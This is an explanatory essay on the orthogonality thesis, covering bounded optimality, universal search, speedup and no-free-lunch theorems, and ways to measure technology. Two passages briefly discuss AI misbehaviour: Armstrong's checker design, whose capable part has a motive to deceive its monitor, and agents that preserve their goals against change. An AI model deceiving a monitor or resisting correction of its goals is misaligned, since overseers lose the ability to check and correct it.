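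Gaps of this size can arise without any difference in goals. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that has to read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, so the single network would narrowly fail a 95% test.

In this framework the utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain any description of it. The best program for making paperclips sets the standard whether it wants paperclips or makes them for some other reason, like the workers the aliens pay.

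### Forgiving a constant factor

Exact optimality is a fragile standard, because a program can lose it by using a slightly slow instruction. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there are numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n greater than n₀.

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, and V* is a program's lowest score in any environment of complexity n. In other words, in all sufficiently complex environments, l would do at least as well as any rival if it ran on a machine k times as fast.

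The looser standard makes general results possible. For example, Russell and Subramanian build a single program that works for any deadline by running the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline.

Christiano's condition is much stricter, because it requires k to approach 1 as agents become more sophisticated. If a goal doubles the computation an agent needs at every size, the agent is asymptotically bounded-optimal with k = 2, but its efficiency stays at 50%, so it fails Christiano's condition. An agent that needs a million times as much computation is also asymptotically bounded-optimal, although Russell and Subramanian say they would not be happy with an enormous k.

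In his comments on Arbital, Christiano argued for being strict because he thought it was easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. Asymptotic bounded optimality can't separate these cases, since 10 and 1,000,000 are both constant factors. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what computational complexity implies for AI, also points out that two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ in speed by several orders of magnitude because one has better code and hardware.

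A strict standard can still accept imperfect answers. The same essay mentions a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible by 2007, while the largest such problem it lists as solved exactly has 85,900 cities. Eliminating the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computation. But Christiano's condition compares an agent with other agents that have the same resources, and they can't do that much computation either.

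### What universal search guarantees

We can try to reach the standard without knowing which program is best. The computer scientist Leonid Levin described a method in 1973 for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The method runs every possible program at once, gives a program of length l a share 2^(−l) of the computing time, and checks whatever the programs print. If some program p of length l can find the answer, the search takes at most

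2^l × (p's running time + the time to check its answer).

The factor 2^l stays the same however large the numbers get, so Levin's search is slower than p by at most a constant factor. But for a program only 100 binary digits long, that factor is about 10^30, so work that takes p one second could take the search 4 × 10^22 years.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the multiplying factor to 5. His algorithm starts from any correct but possibly slow program for a problem, or just a precise specification, and runs three processes side by side:

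1. One process, with 10% of the time, goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program solves the problem and never takes longer than a certain time limit.
2. Another 10% goes to calculating these time limits for the input in question.
3. The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it finishes.

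If p is any program with such a proof, and t_p(x) is its proven time limit on input x, the algorithm's total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c.

The 5 comes from the third process. Repeated doubling may make it use up to four times t_p(x), and it gets only 80% of the computing time, so the total is 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x). The constants c and d depend on p but not on the input. For large enough inputs, and if the time limits are easy to calculate, the algorithm therefore runs at almost a fifth of the speed of the fastest provable program, without being told which program that is.

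The constant c makes the algorithm useless in practice. It is roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) times the number of steps needed to check one proof, where L is the length of the proof in binary digits. If the proof is 1,000 digits long, about as much information as 125 letters of text, and checking a proof takes only one step, c is still almost 10^303 steps. A machine that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36.

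Multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, shows how large a problem might have to be before the guarantee matters. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps for matrices with n rows. If a much faster, undiscovered method existed and its proof were 1,000 digits long, Hutter's algorithm would find and use it, but would overtake the schoolbook method only when the matrices had nearly 10^101 rows. Hutter presents the result partly as a warning against ignoring constants.

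The bound doesn't depend on the agent's goal. An agent could use the algorithm to plan a paperclip factory or a hospital, and the same factor of 5 would apply. But the algorithm requires a precisely specified problem, and Hutter says it doesn't help at all with poorly specified ones. A factor of 5 would also fail the 95% test if we measured efficiency by computation.

### Problems without a fastest program

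Hutter considers only programs with a proof of correctness and a proven time limit. He needs this restriction because, by a theorem Manuel Blum published in 1967, some computable problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is far faster. The blog post Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2005) gives an extreme example, a problem for which any program that takes t steps can be replaced by one that takes only about log t. If one program needs 2^1000 steps on some large input, another needs about 1,000, and a third may need about 10.

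The proof constructs an artificial problem from a numbered list of all possible programs. To find the answer for input x, we run the first x programs, each with its own time limit, and choose an answer that differs from the output of every program that finishes in time. Programs early in the list get vastly longer limits than later ones. Each program needs to be contradicted only once, because one wrong answer means it doesn't solve the problem. A program that does solve the problem must therefore exceed its own limit on all but finitely many inputs.

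After some point, program 1 will never be contradicted again, so running it wastes time. A faster solution stores the answers up to that point in a table and leaves out program 1. A still faster one has a longer table and leaves out programs 1 and 2. We can continue like this forever, and each step removes the slowest part of what remains.

*Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) explains two important limits on the theorem. First, no general procedure can produce the faster program from the slower one. In the construction above, for example, nobody can calculate how long the table has to be, because that would require predicting which programs will ever finish in time. Second, the faster program may still be slower on any finite number of inputs. If it is faster only on inputs beyond 10^1000, it has no practical value.

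The theorem is compatible with bounded optimality. The ever-faster programs also get longer, and eventually they become too long to fit into a given machine. On any machine with fixed memory, some program is still the best.

The theorem does rule out a single program that is the best, or within a constant factor of the best, on machines of every size. For Blum's problem, no program is even asymptotically bounded-optimal. To state Christiano's condition safely, we should therefore compare the sequence of the best paperclip maximizers for each size of machine with the sequence of the best agents of any kind for each size. The ratio between them is well defined at every size even if no program appears twice in either sequence.

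Blum's problem is contrived, and he also found problems that programs can't speed up much. But something similar may happen with useful problems. A reader of Computational Complexity pointed to Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd's result on matrix multiplication. Within a large family of methods, none achieves the lowest possible rate of growth in the number of steps, so there is always a slightly better one for large enough matrices. An agent that multiplies matrices might therefore keep changing its method as its computer grows, whatever its goal.

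### Averaging over every possible environment

The standard also depends on which environments we include. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorems cover the case where we include all of them and weight them equally.

Suppose an agent can test two of three boxes, and each box either contains a prize or is empty. Whichever two boxes the agent tests, and in whatever order, it finds at least one prize in six of the eight possible arrangements. This is true even if the agent chooses the second box based on what it found in the first. With more boxes and more kinds of prize, every way of searching without repetition still does equally well when averaged over all arrangements.

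On this average, a paperclip maximizer and an agent that chose boxes at random would both be exactly as efficient as any other agent that made the same number of tests, and both would pass the 95% test. The theorems therefore show that a ranking that gives every environment equal weight can't measure capability, and they don't support the orthogonality thesis.

Real environments have regularities that an agent can learn from. If boxes next to a prize usually contain prizes too, an agent that searches near its first success will do better than one that searches elsewhere. Universal intelligence assumes regularity by giving more weight to simple environments, which is why its scores depend on the reference machine. Under Russell and Subramanian's definition, the user instead specifies how probable each environment is. For the 95% test, the natural choice is the world in which both agents would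 operate. The no-free-lunch theorems also count only the number of tests, so they can't be used to determine which of two agents needs less computation to choose them.

We can't avoid choosing environments by requiring an agent to eventually learn to do as well as possible in any of them. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no agent can meet the strong version of this requirement. Roughly, an action that has always been useless might become the best one later, so the agent has to keep trying it, and each attempt hurts its performance. In some cases an agent can meet a weaker version, but the one they construct is not computable. These limits apply whatever the agent wants, which is a reason to compare agents with each other instead of with a perfect learner.

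### Evidence from designs without resource limits

The thesis is nearly trivial for designs with unlimited computation, such as AIXI, and Arbital uses them to argue against the claim that all minds must share a certain goal. But the simplest of these designs describe an agent that can't examine or change itself, so they leave open whether self-reflection would push agents towards particular goals. Later designs are more realistic. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, describes a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is part of the world and the world can modify it. The framework's formula for expected utility doesn't specify a utility function, and Leuenberger doesn't define one either, because the rest of the theory is the same for any utility function. He says that finding efficient approximations would require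 a new direction of research.

Arbital also cites work on tiling agents, which can approve a successor or a modified version of themselves that keeps the same goal. By early 2017, researchers had described such agents for any choice of utility function. The computing time these agents needed grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. If the time were exactly 2^(2^n) steps for a statement of n symbols, five symbols would take about 4 billion steps and ten would take about 10^308.

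According to Arbital, these designs put the burden of proof on the sceptic. A sceptic who thinks every AI will end up valuing all sapient life has to claim that researchers can make the doubly exponential procedure efficient for that goal but not for making paperclips. Each time researchers find a faster procedure that works for any goal, the sceptic has to narrow that claim.

This is a good reply to people who think only one goal is possible, but it doesn't answer Christiano's objection that we can learn nothing about efficiency from such designs.

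Hutter's figures support Christiano. AIXI-tl, the computable variant of AIXI, is superior to every agent limited to time t and space l, but Hutter gives its own computing time as of the order of t × 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, AIXI-tl needs about 10^301 times as long as the agents it beats, so the result doesn't cover agents with the same resources as AIXI-tl.

A large overhead can also hide differences between goals. Suppose a design spends 10^300 steps on overhead whatever its goal, and then 10 more steps if the agent wants paperclips or 1,000 more if it wants healthy children. The two agents' total computing times are practically identical. Without the overhead, the agent that wants healthy children would need a hundred times as much computation as the other. Equal efficiency among extremely wasteful designs is therefore very weak evidence about efficient ones.

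Russell and Subramanian have a more relevant result, though only for very simple agents. In their model, a learning program builds an agent from a set of decision procedures, estimates how good each one is, and puts the best ones in order. They prove that, with high probability, the agent's score falls short of the best possible by at most

ε + 2ε_q,

where ε is the largest error in the learned procedures and ε_q is the largest error in the estimates of their quality. If the best possible score is 0.8, and the errors are 0.02 and 0.01, the agent scores at least 0.76, or 95% of the best.

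The theorem makes no assumption about what the correct decisions look like, so it applies equally to a machine that sorts letters and one that sorts paperclips. However, it covers only agents that choose among ready-made procedures and finish learning before they start work. It also compares each agent with the best one for the same task. An agent that plans over years and can modify itself might have disadvantages that this model leaves out.

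### Three grades of the thesis

The orthogonality thesis can take three forms, which differ in how much inefficiency they allow. Let e(G, n) be the efficiency of the best agent with goal G on a machine of size n, divided by the efficiency of the best agent with any goal on the same machine.

1. **Existence at any cost.** For every goal G, some agent with that goal reaches any given level of capability on a large enough machine.
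2. **Within a fixed fraction.** For every goal G and every size n, e(G, n) is at least c, where c is a fixed number such as 0.95.
3. **Asymptotic equivalence.** For every goal G, e(G, n) approaches 1 as n grows.

All three exclude contradictory goals and goals that nobody could make progress on even for pay.

The designs without resource limits are strong evidence for the first grade, which is enough to answer someone who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be moral. They provide almost no evidence for the other two grades, because a paperclip maximizer that needs 10^300 times as much computation as its rivals satisfies the first grade even though it could never run in practice.

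In the second grade, it matters whether one value of c has to work for all goals. Suppose describing a goal takes computation, and more complicated goals take a larger share of it on every machine. One goal might leave its agent at 99% efficiency, another at 50% and another at 1%. Each goal then has its own c, but there may be no single c above zero that works for all of them. This question doesn't arise for Yudkowsky's 95% test, which covers only paperclips.

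Universal search comes closest to a general argument for the second grade. It gives every agent the same method for solving precisely specified problems. On large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as much computation as the fastest provable program. That corresponds to a c of about 0.2 for this part of an agent's work, but only on problems larger than any physical machine will handle. For machines that could exist, both the second and the third grade depend on whether keeping and pursuing a particular goal uses up resources, which can't be determined from the speedup and no-free-lunch theorems.

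## Defining and measuring technological sophistication

The 95% test also requires the paperclip maximizer to be about 100% as technologically sophisticated as any other agent with equivalent resources. The exchange on Arbital doesn't define technological sophistication, so we need a definition that separates what an agent can do to the physical world from how well it thinks.

Cognitive efficiency leads to better technology over time, but at any given moment an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. Suppose an excellent reasoner starts in a forest with a knife and no library. It soon works out how to turn the local ore into steel wire, but makes perhaps ten crude paperclips in its first year. A second agent reasons badly but has inherited an automatic factory, and makes ten million paperclips by pressing a button. The first agent has higher cognitive efficiency, and the second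 has better technology. If a bearing in the factory breaks, the second agent can't replace it, while the first will probably have a furnace within a few years.

Power over people is different from both. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that such power comes mainly from authority and other people's trust. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. A head of state can order a bridge without knowing any engineering. If we credited agents with every technique they can get others to use, a politician would become more technologically sophisticated by winning an election. For the 95% test, we should count only what an agent can do with the resources we give it.

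### Possible definitions

We could define an agent's technology as the set of physical transformations, such as turning ore into steel or sunlight into electricity, that it can carry out by a given deadline. One agent is more sophisticated than another if it can do everything the other can and something else. This definition doesn't depend on prices, weights or anyone's goal. But it ranks two agents only when one set contains the other. If one agent can make only steel and aircraft, and another only steel and vaccines, neither is more sophisticated by this definition.

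Two agents would often each have techniques the other lacks. If a coin toss decided whether each agent had each of 20 techniques, one agent's set would contain the other's in only about 0.6% of cases. Containment is more common in practice because real techniques depend on one another. For example, an agent that can build a jet engine can usually make steel too.

Bostrom describes better technology, at its simplest, as more efficient ways of turning given inputs into valued outputs. This suggests measuring output per unit of matter and energy. If one agent gets 50 grams of wire from a megajoule and another gets 40, the second is 80% as sophisticated at making wire. If agents make more than one product, we need to weight the products, and the weights depend on who is valuing them. Bostrom's example is the mechanized loom. It made weaving more efficient, but handloom weavers may have had good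 reasons to oppose it, because it threatened to make their skills worthless.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* instead lists thresholds that would make an AI important whatever else it could do. They include infrastructure that quickly copies itself, a strong mastery of biology, and molecular nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule. One route to nanotechnology is to predict how proteins fold, then design new proteins, then use those to build the first tiny machines. AI programs such as AlphaFold have since largely achieved the first step. Nanotechnology stands out because its mechanical operations are very fast and atoms are in effect an endless supply of perfectly made parts. Ordinary factories that build more factories could be just as decisive given enough time.

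Another example is a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures most of its light. If a computer program is building one, it makes no practical difference whether a philosopher would call the program intelligent. Thresholds like these apply to agents with any goal and are easy to check, but they don't give a percentage, and two agents past the same threshold could still be centuries apart in technology. Arbital also treats the engineering skill needed to develop such a capability as a threshold. An agent in a forest with just a knife could have that skill without the capability, so a measure of technology should count only the capability.

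Bostrom's idea of technological maturity gives us a scale with an upper limit. A civilization is technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. For some techniques, we can calculate the maximum from physics. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most half of the heat into work, so one that converts 45% has reached 90% of the limit. We could calculate similar percentages for solar cells, computer chips and chemical plants, and average them.

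The limits are the same for a paperclip maximizer and a medical agent, so this definition is the most promising one for the 95% test. We don't know all the limits, though, and the average still depends on how much weight each technique gets. The weights matter less as agents approach the limits, because if an agent has reached at least 99% of the limit in every technique, any weighted average will also be at least 99%.

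### Energy use and the Kardashev scale

In 1964, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilizations by the power they use. A Type I civilization uses about as much as humanity did at the time, which he put at 4 × 10^12 watts. Type II uses the whole output of a star, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and Type III uses the output of a galaxy, about 4 × 10^37. Carl Sagan later proposed a continuous version, which starts Type I at 10^16 watts:

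K = (log10 P − 6) / 10,

where P is the power in watts. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so its K is 0.73.

The scale mixes size with sophistication, and an improvement in technology can lower the score. Adding nine planets with the same population and machines as Earth would multiply total power by ten and raise K to 0.83, although nobody would have learned a new technique. If everyone on Earth instead found a way to do the same work with half the energy, K would fall to 0.70.

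The score also depends on what an agent wants. A paperclip maximizer can use every watt it gets, while an agent that only wants to tend one garden may know the same techniques and use very little power. A high K is some evidence of sophistication, because nobody can capture a star's output with steam engines and coal mines. But K isn't useful for the 95% test, which gives both agents equivalent resources. If they use the same amount of energy, they have the same K, however well they use it.

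### How researchers measure technology in human societies

Economists measure technology by what is left over after they have accounted for inputs. In Robert Solow's growth model of 1956, as *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* explains, the relationship between an economy's inputs and its outputs at a given time is its "level" of technology. In symbols,

Y = A × F(K, L),

where Y is output, K is capital (here machines and buildings), L is labour, F is a production function and A is total factor productivity.

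Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and the owners of capital receive a third of income. The extra capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and the extra labour for about 0.7, so A must have grown by about 1.3%. In 1957 Solow applied this method to US data from 1909 to 1949. Output per hour of work had roughly doubled, and he attributed seven eighths of the increase to technical change and the rest to additional capital.

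Total factor productivity includes everything that the inputs don't explain, such as better management and errors in the data. Economists have also long argued over whether one production function can describe a whole economy. Another problem arises for agents with unusual goals, because economists add up different products at market prices. At human prices, a planet that made only paperclips would appear to produce very little value, even if the paperclips were excellent. The method works better if both agents make the same product from the same inputs, because we can then compare physical quantities.

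Anthropologists need a method that works for societies without markets. In *An Anthropological Analysis of Food-Getting Technology*, Oswalt (1976) counted the tools people use to get food and the distinct parts in each tool, which he called technounits. A plain digging stick has one technounit, while a spear with a shaft, a stone point and a binding has three. The number of tools measures how rich a toolkit is, and the total number of technounits measures its complexity.

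*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) applied Oswalt's method to 40 farming and herding groups, including the Hopi, the Tuareg and the Yanomami. Larger groups had more tools, with more parts in total. On logarithmic scales, population size alone accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. A model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich may explain this. In the model, people who copy the most skilled person usually do worse and only occasionally do better, but these lucky improvements happen more often in a large population. If he is right, a society can acquire better technology without anyone becoming cleverer, which is a good reason to measure technology separately from thinking.

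The results for hunter-gatherers are different. An earlier study by Collard and others of 20 groups found no effect of population size. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) describes several surveys of hunter-gatherers in which the risk of running out of food predicted toolkit complexity better than population density did. *Technological variability at Sibudu Cave*, a study of a Stone Age site in South Africa, gives one theory of why risk matters, which is that people who are unlikely to go hungry have less need for complex, reliable tools.

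So the number of parts depends partly on what people need, not just on what they can make. This is a serious problem when comparing agents with different goals, which will often need different things. A better design can also have fewer parts. General Electric replaced an aircraft fuel nozzle made of about 20 parts with a single 3D-printed piece, an improvement that would register as a decline on Oswalt's measure. Some archaeologists count the steps in making a tool instead, but an agent that found a shorter way to make the same tool would also score lower.

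*Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010) records which technologies were present in the territories of today's countries at three dates. Its list for 1500 has 24 technologies, including muskets, the magnetic compass, paper and steel. It scores each territory from 0 to 1 in agriculture, transport, communications, industry and the military, then averages the five scores. Because the list has eight military technologies and two industrial ones, acquiring muskets adds 0.025 to the index and acquiring steel adds 0.1. In 1500, Western Europe scored 0.94 and China 0.88.

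Comin and colleagues then adjusted the index for migration, so that a country's score reflects the technology of the places its current population came from. Differences in the adjusted index for 1500 were associated with 78% of the gap in income per person, on a logarithmic scale, between Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa in 2002. They do not conclude that technology in 1500 caused the gap, because a third factor could have influenced both.

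A checklist like this could work for other agents if it listed techniques useful for almost any goal, such as generating electricity. But Comin and colleagues acknowledge that their index ranks technologies the same way for everyone, although the best technology may depend on local circumstances. The Aztecs made wheeled toys but not carts, perhaps because they lacked good roads. The researchers also filled some gaps in the historical record by assuming that a country with an advanced technology had the simpler ones too. For Portugal and Germany, they took large warships as evidence of muskets and field artillery. This assumption is reasonable for Europe in 1500, but an AI might build spacecraft without ever having had a reason to make muskets.

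### Why the test asks for about 100%

Yudkowsky did not explain why he asked for about 100% in technology but only 95% in cognition. A plausible reason is that physics limits technology. An engine at the physical limit does the same amount of work whether it powers a paperclip factory or a hospital. An agent that thinks slightly less efficiently than its rival will discover each improvement later, but if there is a last improvement, it will eventually reach it.

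Suppose a fast agent halves its distance from the ceiling every 10 years, and a slow agent makes progress at 95% of that speed. The table shows how close each gets to the ceiling. For comparison, the last column shows what would happen if there were no ceiling and the fast agent's technology doubled every 10 years.

| Years | Fast agent | Slow agent | Slow agent relative to fast | Slow agent relative to fast, without a ceiling |
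|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.0% | 48.2% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| 50 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 99.4% | 84.1% |
| 100 | 99.90% | 99.86% | 99.96% | 70.7% |

The slow agent almost catches up if technology has a ceiling, but otherwise falls further and further behind. Waiting doesn't help with cognition in the same way. If having a certain goal uses up 5% of an agent's computation, it will still use up 5% a century later, even if the agent has by then found the best possible way to think. A figure of about 100% for technology is therefore consistent with a lower one for cognition, but only for agents that have had time to get close to the ceiling. The slow agent in the table is still 3.5% behind after 10 years.

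Christiano thought asymptotic equivalence was less interesting for technology than for cognition. But he noted that the two coincide when the measure of technology has a lot of headroom and when technology includes cognitive tasks, and the ceiling argument fails in both cases. The engine in the earlier example has little headroom, because at most half of the heat can be turned into work. Drug discovery has an enormous amount, because by a common estimate about 10^60 small molecules could in principle be drugs, far too many to test. If sophistication means the number of molecules an agent has tested, no agent will get near the maximum, and one that works 5% more slowly will stay 5% behind.

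Counting cognitive tasks as technology has a similar effect. Suppose we count "designing a new drug within an hour on a given computer" as a technique. An agent that needs exactly an hour has this technique, but one that thinks at 95% of its speed needs 63 minutes and doesn't. To keep the two figures separate, we have to restrict technology to physical processes and measure how close they are to their limits.

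### Agents that learn different things

The ceiling argument assumes that both agents work on the same techniques, but an agent may have little reason to learn what its goal doesn't require. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a blog essay, describes how this happens in machine learning. In one kind of system, the model of the world, the planning procedure and the reward function are separate parts, and a programmer can replace any of them. This flexibility takes a lot of resources, because the model has to include information that might be useful for some other goal. Training a whole system on a single reward, as researchers did with early deep Q-learning programs, takes fewer resources. Such a system learns only what helps it earn that reward, and it can't recover the information it ignored.

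In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with its main point. He considered two agents with different interests and the same amount of computation, and assumed a design that could far exceed human ability. One agent would almost certainly know more about metallurgy, he wrote, and the other more about prime numbers. He did not see this as evidence against the orthogonality thesis, which claims only that such agents can exist and doesn't require them to know the same things.

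It does make the requirement of about 100% harder to interpret. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a medical agent have reached these percentages of the physical limits (the figures are invented):

| Technique | Paperclip maximizer | Medical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Generating electricity | 99% | 99% |
| Making computer chips | 99% | 99% |
| Metallurgy | 99% | 90% |
| Manufacturing drugs | 60% | 98% |

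On average, the paperclip maximizer has reached 89% of the limits and the medical agent 96.5%, so the paperclip maximizer is 92% as sophisticated. If we leave out drugs, the paperclip maximizer is ahead, 99% to 96%. If we count only electricity and chips, which both agents need, they are equal.

Real differences might be smaller than this, because techniques that serve one purpose often help with others. Comin and colleagues collected many examples from economic historians. Clockmaking led to precision machinery for factories, and canned food contributed to the germ theory of disease. Penicillin required mass chemical production as well as a mould that kills bacteria. A medical agent that needs surgical instruments and steel tanks will learn a good deal of metallurgy, and a paperclip maximizer that runs steelworks will learn some chemistry.

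More time would also narrow the gap in metallurgy. Byrnes held computation fixed, so studying steel left less time for other subjects. An agent that keeps thinking for centuries has time to study both. But it may still never study a technique it has no use for, so the paperclip maximizer could stay at 60% in drugs forever without making a mistake. Bostrom lists this lack of use among the reasons even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped.

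We could deal with this by again paying each agent to do the other's work, but giving it a year to learn first. Any remaining gap would partly reflect how quickly each agent learns, which belongs under cognitive efficiency.

A simpler solution is to give both agents the same technical library at the start. This is fair because the 95% test is only about whether a sufficiently capable paperclip maximizer could exist, and such an agent could have the medical agent's knowledge built in. If the library filled 0.1% of its memory, the paperclip maximizer would have all the medical agent's techniques and only slightly lower cognitive efficiency, and a shortfall of up to 5% still passes the test.

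## Whether some goals make an agent less efficient

If a paperclip maximizer starts with the same technical library as its rivals, the 95% test depends on whether wanting paperclips makes it think less efficiently. Nobody has settled this. People who defend the orthogonality thesis usually argue that a capable agent with a strange goal can exist. Critics often grant that but suspect the goal would make the agent permanently less efficient, though perhaps only slightly.

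### Reasons to expect no loss

Arbital argues that instrumental goals are almost as easy to pursue as final ones. For example, fetching milk from the refrigerator in order to drink it is not much harder than fetching it just to have it. For the same reason, a paperclip maximizer would study electromagnetism even without curiosity. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a purely factual question, and agents with different goals can be equally good at answering factual questions.

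The agent still has to decide which facts to investigate. An agent that loves science for its own sake can choose whatever research looks most promising, while a paperclip maximizer also has to estimate whether the research will help it make paperclips. The word "almost" allows for this extra work. So the argument supports the claim that the paperclip maximizer is at least a fixed fraction as efficient as the science-loving agent, and that fraction is probably high. It supports asymptotic equivalence only if the extra work becomes a negligible share of the paperclip maximizer's thinking.

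A second argument is that an agent has a reason to keep its goal. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he currently opposes killing and expects the pill to lead to more deaths. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximizer considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. It needs a criterion for choosing between the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips, which nearly always favors keeping its current goal.

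The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a superintelligence would be excellent at ethical reasoning, and so would notice that its goal was bad. Häggström replies that it could think about ethics as well as we can without changing its goal. For example, an AI that only wants to win at the board game Go might consider the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal". If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the sentence is false, and a more intelligent AI is less likely to believe it. If Häggström is right, an agent can keep wanting something pointless without any defect in its reasoning. He admits that the argument is less secure if there are objective moral truths.

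However, an agent that wants to keep its goal may still need many resources to do so. Geraschenko wrote on Arbital that the Gandhi argument shows only that agents will try to preserve their preferences, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. The argument therefore supports the existence of capable agents with strange goals, but doesn't show how efficient they would be.

### What someone who denies the thesis has to accept

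Armstrong's 2013 paper, *General purpose intelligence*, asks what would follow if no efficient agent in our world could have a certain goal G. It would follow that:

- Armstrong's imagined designer with unlimited resources would fail to produce an efficient agent with that goal.
- A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail even if it had a million years and enormous resources, and so would any alien society.
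- A rich society devoted to G could not achieve it, because the society as a whole would then be an efficient agent with that goal.
- No training by reward and no evolutionary pressure could ever produce such an agent.

If G is making paperclips, these claims are very hard to believe. But a critic could claim only that no paperclip maximizer can be more than 93% as efficient as the best agent with some other goal. The society in Armstrong's list would then still succeed in building a brilliant paperclip maximizer, though one at least 7% less efficient than that best agent, and this is not hard to believe. Armstrong's list is good evidence that capable paperclip maximizers could run on real machines and some evidence against enormous losses of efficiency, but it is no evidence about small losses.

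Another of Armstrong's ideas gives a rough limit on the loss of efficiency. If someone holds a gun to your head, you will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong suggests putting the worker and the gunman into one program. One part is capable and has survival as its main goal, and the other checks its progress and erases it if it stops making paperclips. If checking uses 3% of the computation, the capable part still has 97%, which may be enough to pass the 95% test. This works only for goals that are easy to check, and the capable part has a motive to deceive the checker. Armstrong proposed the design for AI of about human ability, and deception would be a bigger problem with a superhuman AI.

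### Christiano's three mechanisms

In his comments on Arbital, Christiano suggested three ways a goal might use up resources, but he thought the more important point was that "we really don't know what's going on here".

The first involves the many varied processes that a powerful agent may contain, some of which may become good at getting themselves copied instead of serving the agent's goal. A paperclip maximizer would have to keep suppressing these. An agent that only wants to expand its influence might use fewer resources on suppressing them, because it could let its character change in whatever direction competition favoured.

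Jessica Taylor's essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* describes a similar danger. Researchers have often found that when a design with separate beliefs and values searches through enough possible programs, it may come across one that takes over the whole system, which Taylor calls an optimization daemon. A commenter was confident that designers could protect an agent with something like an immune system. This would keep the paperclip maximizer's goal safe, but it would also use resources, which would be a disadvantage if the influence-seeker didn't need the same protection. Christiano conceded that all competent agents might need it, in which case the paperclip maximizer would be at no disadvantage. Animals are some evidence for this, since they need defences against cancer even though natural selection favours reproduction.

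Christiano's second mechanism is that some of the most useful learning methods may work only with signals the agent receives directly, such as a reward. Redirecting such a method towards paperclips in the outside world might use a constant fraction of the agent's resources. Even a small constant fraction would rule out asymptotic equivalence, though the agent could still pass the 95% test. The thesis requires only one efficient design, which could use other learning methods. This avoids the problem only if those methods are equally good, and nobody knows whether they are.

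The third mechanism is the overhead of carrying information about the goal through a large system. An agent that devotes a billionth of its storage to a 1,000-bit goal has one copy of the goal for every trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, of storage. Most parts smaller than that have no copy of their own, so they can serve the goal only by following instructions from elsewhere. Christiano suspected that this might not be enough, because an agent may be unable to direct generic behaviour towards a goal that isn't already built into that behaviour. Agents with more complicated goals would then have to do at least slightly more work.

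An agent could save space by storing a short reference to its goal, such as "whatever is written in that envelope". But Christiano noted that the reference might be longer than the simplest possible goal, so an agent with the simplest goal would keep a small advantage.

### Paying once or paying in every decision

How much this third mechanism matters depends on how often the agent has to consult its goal. Suppose every decision takes 1,000 operations. Agent A reads its goal once a second, which takes 50,000 operations, and then gives instructions that the rest of the system follows without knowing the goal. Agent B consults its goal in every decision, which takes 40 of the 1,000 operations. (All these figures are invented.)

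| Decisions per second | Operations per second | Share A spends on its goal | Share B spends on its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 5% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 0.05% | 4% |
| 10 million | 10 billion | 0.0005% | 4% |

If efficiency is proportional to the remaining computation, both agents pass the 95% test at all three sizes, though A barely passes on the smallest machine. A's loss disappears as the machines grow, while B's remains.

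Suppose the goal takes ten times as much computation to read and to consult, as human values might. A loses half its computation on the smallest machine, but only 0.005% on the largest. B loses 40% on every machine and always fails the test. A complicated goal is therefore a serious handicap only for an agent that has to keep consulting it. Such a handicap may be why Christiano thought the thesis was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

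Human organizations fall somewhere between A and B. A factory worker can follow most instructions without knowing what the company is for, but has to understand its purpose when something unexpected happens. If large minds are similar, the size of the loss depends on how many of their decisions involve unexpected events.

### Circular preferences

Some preferences make an agent worse at getting what it wants. An agent with circular preferences might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has A, it will pay a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again and three fewer pennies, and is willing to repeat the same trades.

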